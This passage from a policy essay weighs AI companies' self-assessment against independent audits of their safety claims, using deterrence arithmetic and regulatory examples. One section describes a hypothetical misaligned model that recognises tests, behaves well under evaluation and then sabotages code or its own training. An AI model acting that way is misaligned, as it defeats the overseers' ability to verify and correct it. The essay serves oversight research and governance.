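An illustrative gain of $50 million is not a large sum for a leading developer. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at nearly $20 billion, or more than $50 million a day.

| Probability of detection | Fine and other losses needed to deter a $50 million lie |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $1 billion |
| 20% | More than $250 million |
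| 50% | More than $100 million |
| 80% | More than $62.5 million |

At a 20% chance of detection, a company would need to face a loss of $250 million to be deterred. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.4% of that. The rest would have to come from customers, courts and investors, unless a prosecutor could prove 250 separate violations. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would be enough by itself, though the European Commission might impose much less.

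The calculation assumes that a company keeps its gain even if someone catches it. If regulators can take the gain away, for instance by making the company withdraw the model before it has earned anything, honesty pays when *d* × (*F* + *R*) exceeds (1 − *d*) × *G*. The losses needed to deter the company then fall from $250 million to $200 million. A duty to correct can therefore also strengthen deterrence. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines cannot cover the full harm of a disaster that would do more damage than the company is worth.

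This reasoning covers lies but not honest errors, because a company that believes its claim does not think it is taking a risk. Penalties can still make such a company more careful if they also apply to mistakes. With *d* at 20% and total losses of $250 million, an extra test that cut the chance of a false claim by one percentage point would be worth $500,000 to the company (0.01 × 0.2 × $250 million). California's good-faith exception removes the penalty for reasonable mistakes, so only the company's other losses would count. A stricter rule would encourage more testing, but it might also lead companies to claim and publish less.

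A second evaluator is a more direct remedy for honest error. Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and so do the tests of an outside team using its own methods. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the outside team only reviews the company's data, it may make the same mistakes, and both could still miss the ability close to 20% of the time.

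### Three claims compared

The conditions give very different answers for three claims that a company might make about a model.

| Condition | It refuses 98% of requests on a public benchmark | It cannot help someone make a biological weapon | It did not sabotage its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard not written by the company alone | Met, if others built the benchmark | Not met for most companies' thresholds | Not met |
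| Tests fixed in advance | Easy | Possible | Possible, but the model may recognise them |
| Results outsiders can reproduce | Yes | Only with special access | Only inside the company |
| Harm that people can notice and reverse | Usually | No | Perhaps neither |
| Duty to correct | Useful | Useful only before an attack | Useful only if someone finds the sabotage |
| Protected whistleblowers | Hardly needed | Useful | Useful, but staff may not know either |
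| Lying costs more than it gains | Likely, because detection is easy | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Can the company's evaluation suffice? | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98% of the 500 harmful requests in a benchmark, but the true rate is 94%. An outsider who repeated the test would expect about 30 failures, give or take roughly 5, where the company had reported 10. Anyone with ordinary access could expose the error cheaply, as long as the company had named the exact model version, its settings and the grading method, so paying an auditor to confirm the figure would add little.

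But the figure is weak evidence about requests outside the benchmark, especially if the company trained the model on the published questions. Secret questions would be a better test of a broader claim. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, has run a pilot with Google that keeps the questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The three staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

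The claim about biological weapons has all four features that Stein and colleagues associate with public auditing. An error could kill many people who never used the model, experts disagree about the risk, good trials are slow and expensive, and the evidence could help an attacker. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in such tests, which need deep access to a model, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit AI. The company could still recruit the participants and run the trial, but someone with access to the full evidence and no stake in the launch should approve the design and judge the results.

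A company's claim that its model *can* help make a weapon needs much less checking than a claim that it can't. The admission usually brings extra safeguards and bad publicity, so the company has less reason to exaggerate, even allowing for Altman's point about marketing. A regulator short of staff could accept such admissions and concentrate on whether the safeguards work and on strong models that companies place below the threshold.

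Sabotage is harder to rule out because the company itself may be deceived. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an imaginary coding assistant. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would deliberately write insecure code. It runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random 1% of the time, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so passing every test would reduce the chance that the assistant was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

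This argument fails if the model can tell tests from real use. Such a model can behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards, so a clean record leaves the odds even, however many tests the company runs. Even if the model cannot tell the difference, tests can miss rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves on average once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 1,000 tests 90% of the time, but would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once over the 10,000 uses in the example. The same reasoning applies to a model that works on the code used to train it or its successor.

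Bigger fines would not help here because the company may sincerely believe its claim. Outsiders who ran more of the same tests could be fooled in the same way. Evidence that does not depend on the model's behavior in tests is more useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessors have the same access as staff who do similar work and examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and the model's alignment. The company could then make narrower claims that assessors could check against the logs, such as what share of its agents' work the monitors covered. Nobody can yet certify the broader claim that no sabotage took place.

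### The case for self-assessment

A company's staff know its models better than outsiders do, have the best tools for elicitation, and can test a model throughout its training. These advantages are a good reason for the company to run most of the tests, but a weaker reason to let it interpret the results alone, because outsiders who know less about the model have found flaws in companies' arguments, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

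Outside assessment also takes time. UNIDO's handbook warns that suppliers can lose sales while waiting for a certificate, and the problem is worse in AI, where Anthropic released three leading models in ten weeks. A separate outside trial before each launch would be excessive for measuring a refusal rate, but a few weeks' delay is worth accepting when the evaluation concerns biological weapons. Assessors who already work inside a company can begin before the model is finished.

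Independent evaluation can be expensive. According to Semafor, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That is less than 1% of the $50 million gain in the example above, so a leading developer can easily afford it. A small company might not be able to, which is a reason to require independent evaluation only for the largest developers or the most dangerous claims.

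Every outsider with access could leak a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI company could show its most sensitive material to only a few of its outside auditors, on its own premises.

Cotra points out that there are few settled standards to audit against, so an outsider's certificate may mean no more than the company's. This is the hardest argument to answer. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board Dean Ball sits, quotes him as arguing that it is "backwards" to punish developers before there are reasonable technical standards for a properly functioning model. Ball also sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a strength.

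However, immature standards weaken self-certification just as much, because a company cannot meaningfully declare that it meets a standard that does not exist. Until better standards exist, an outsider can still give a reasoned opinion and say how confident it is. Ball's own work also supports outside checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers who choose to take part. Ball later contributed, along with many others, to Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so readers should allow for that interest in anything Ball now writes on the subject.

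Developers who joined Ball's scheme would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would reduce *R*, one of the losses that deter false claims. If it cut the total loss in the earlier example from $250 million to $100 million, the certifiers would have to raise the chance of detection from 20% to 50% to keep deterrence at the same level.

### The case against it

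The main objection to self-assessment is that the company profits from a favourable verdict while other people bear much of the risk. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares AI companies with public companies, which do not decide whether their own accounts pass an audit. The conflict of interest is the same, although AI auditors lack the shared rules that accountants have.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outside assessors have interests too. A NIST presentation notes that a third party has no stake in the sale of a product but does have a financial interest in the assessment. UNIDO's handbook says that certifiers who compete for customers may be tempted to be less thorough, and pollution auditors in Gujarat falsely reported that some plants met emissions limits. These are good reasons to change how companies choose and pay assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard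 terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

Self-assessment is also vulnerable to wishful thinking. As a launch date approaches, staff who have worked on a model for months may read an ambiguous result as reassuring without meaning to deceive anyone. An internal review team can help, as Anthropic's did when it criticised the company's 2025 sabotage report. But such a team works for the managers who want to launch, and outsiders may never hear about its objections.

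Outside approval could also create false confidence if the assessors saw too little or applied a weak standard, because readers might trust the claim more than they would have trusted the company's word alone. Transluce has promised to list what OpenAI refused to show it, which is one way to reduce this danger.

### Dividing the work

Regulators have options between complete trust and a complete outside evaluation. The European Union gives its lawmakers a set of assessment procedures that vary in stringency, to match to the level of risk. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

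One way to divide the work is for the AI company to run every test and for outside auditors to repeat a random sample. Suppose a company reports 50 tests and the auditors repeat 10, chosen after the company has committed to its results. If the company falsified one result, the auditors have a 20% chance of including it. If it falsified five, they have a 69% chance of including at least one. If the company would gain $50 million by lying, the loss it must face when caught to be deterred is $250 million in the first case and about $73 million in the second. If one test matters much more than the others, auditors should always repeat it. The calculation assumes that repeating a test would expose a false result. Auditors would also need the company's records of every test it ran to find any that it left off the list.

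Auditors can also check the process and leave the tests to the company. Illinois adopted this approach when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to MINT Research, from January 2028 the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The audits should catch a company that skips a promised test or forgets to switch on a filter, but they will help less if the promises themselves are weak. Gallagher argues that audits cannot solve the problem if the standards behind them are hollow.

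Licensed private bodies could also help with the standards. Gallagher describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and competing licensed private bodies develop technical methods for achieving them. Semafor reported in September 2026 that California had passed a law creating a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release. The FRONTIER Act, as Fortune described it in August, would have similar bodies evaluate whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Semafor doubts that such laws can keep up with the technology, but a law that sets outcomes should go out of date more slowly than one that names particular tests.

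A third arrangement resembles what manufacturers call type approval. An outside body tests a sample of the product, and the maker vouches for the rest. UNIDO's handbook cautions makers against calling the later items "certified", because the outside body never examined them. In AI, outsiders could assess each major new model while the company assessed smaller updates itself. This would save a lot of work, but someone other than the company should decide what counts as a small update, given the dispute over Google's Deep Think and the role of a modified design in the 737 MAX crashes.

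Voluntary promises are a weak basis for any of these arrangements. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 0% for outside verification of its safeguards because its framework said only that it "may engage" outsiders "where appropriate". Schwab and colleagues found that when governments provide for independent checks, these usually happen at certification rather than during development. A check at certification may be early enough to catch a model that would help a customer build a weapon, but a model that sabotages its own training would already have done the damage by then.
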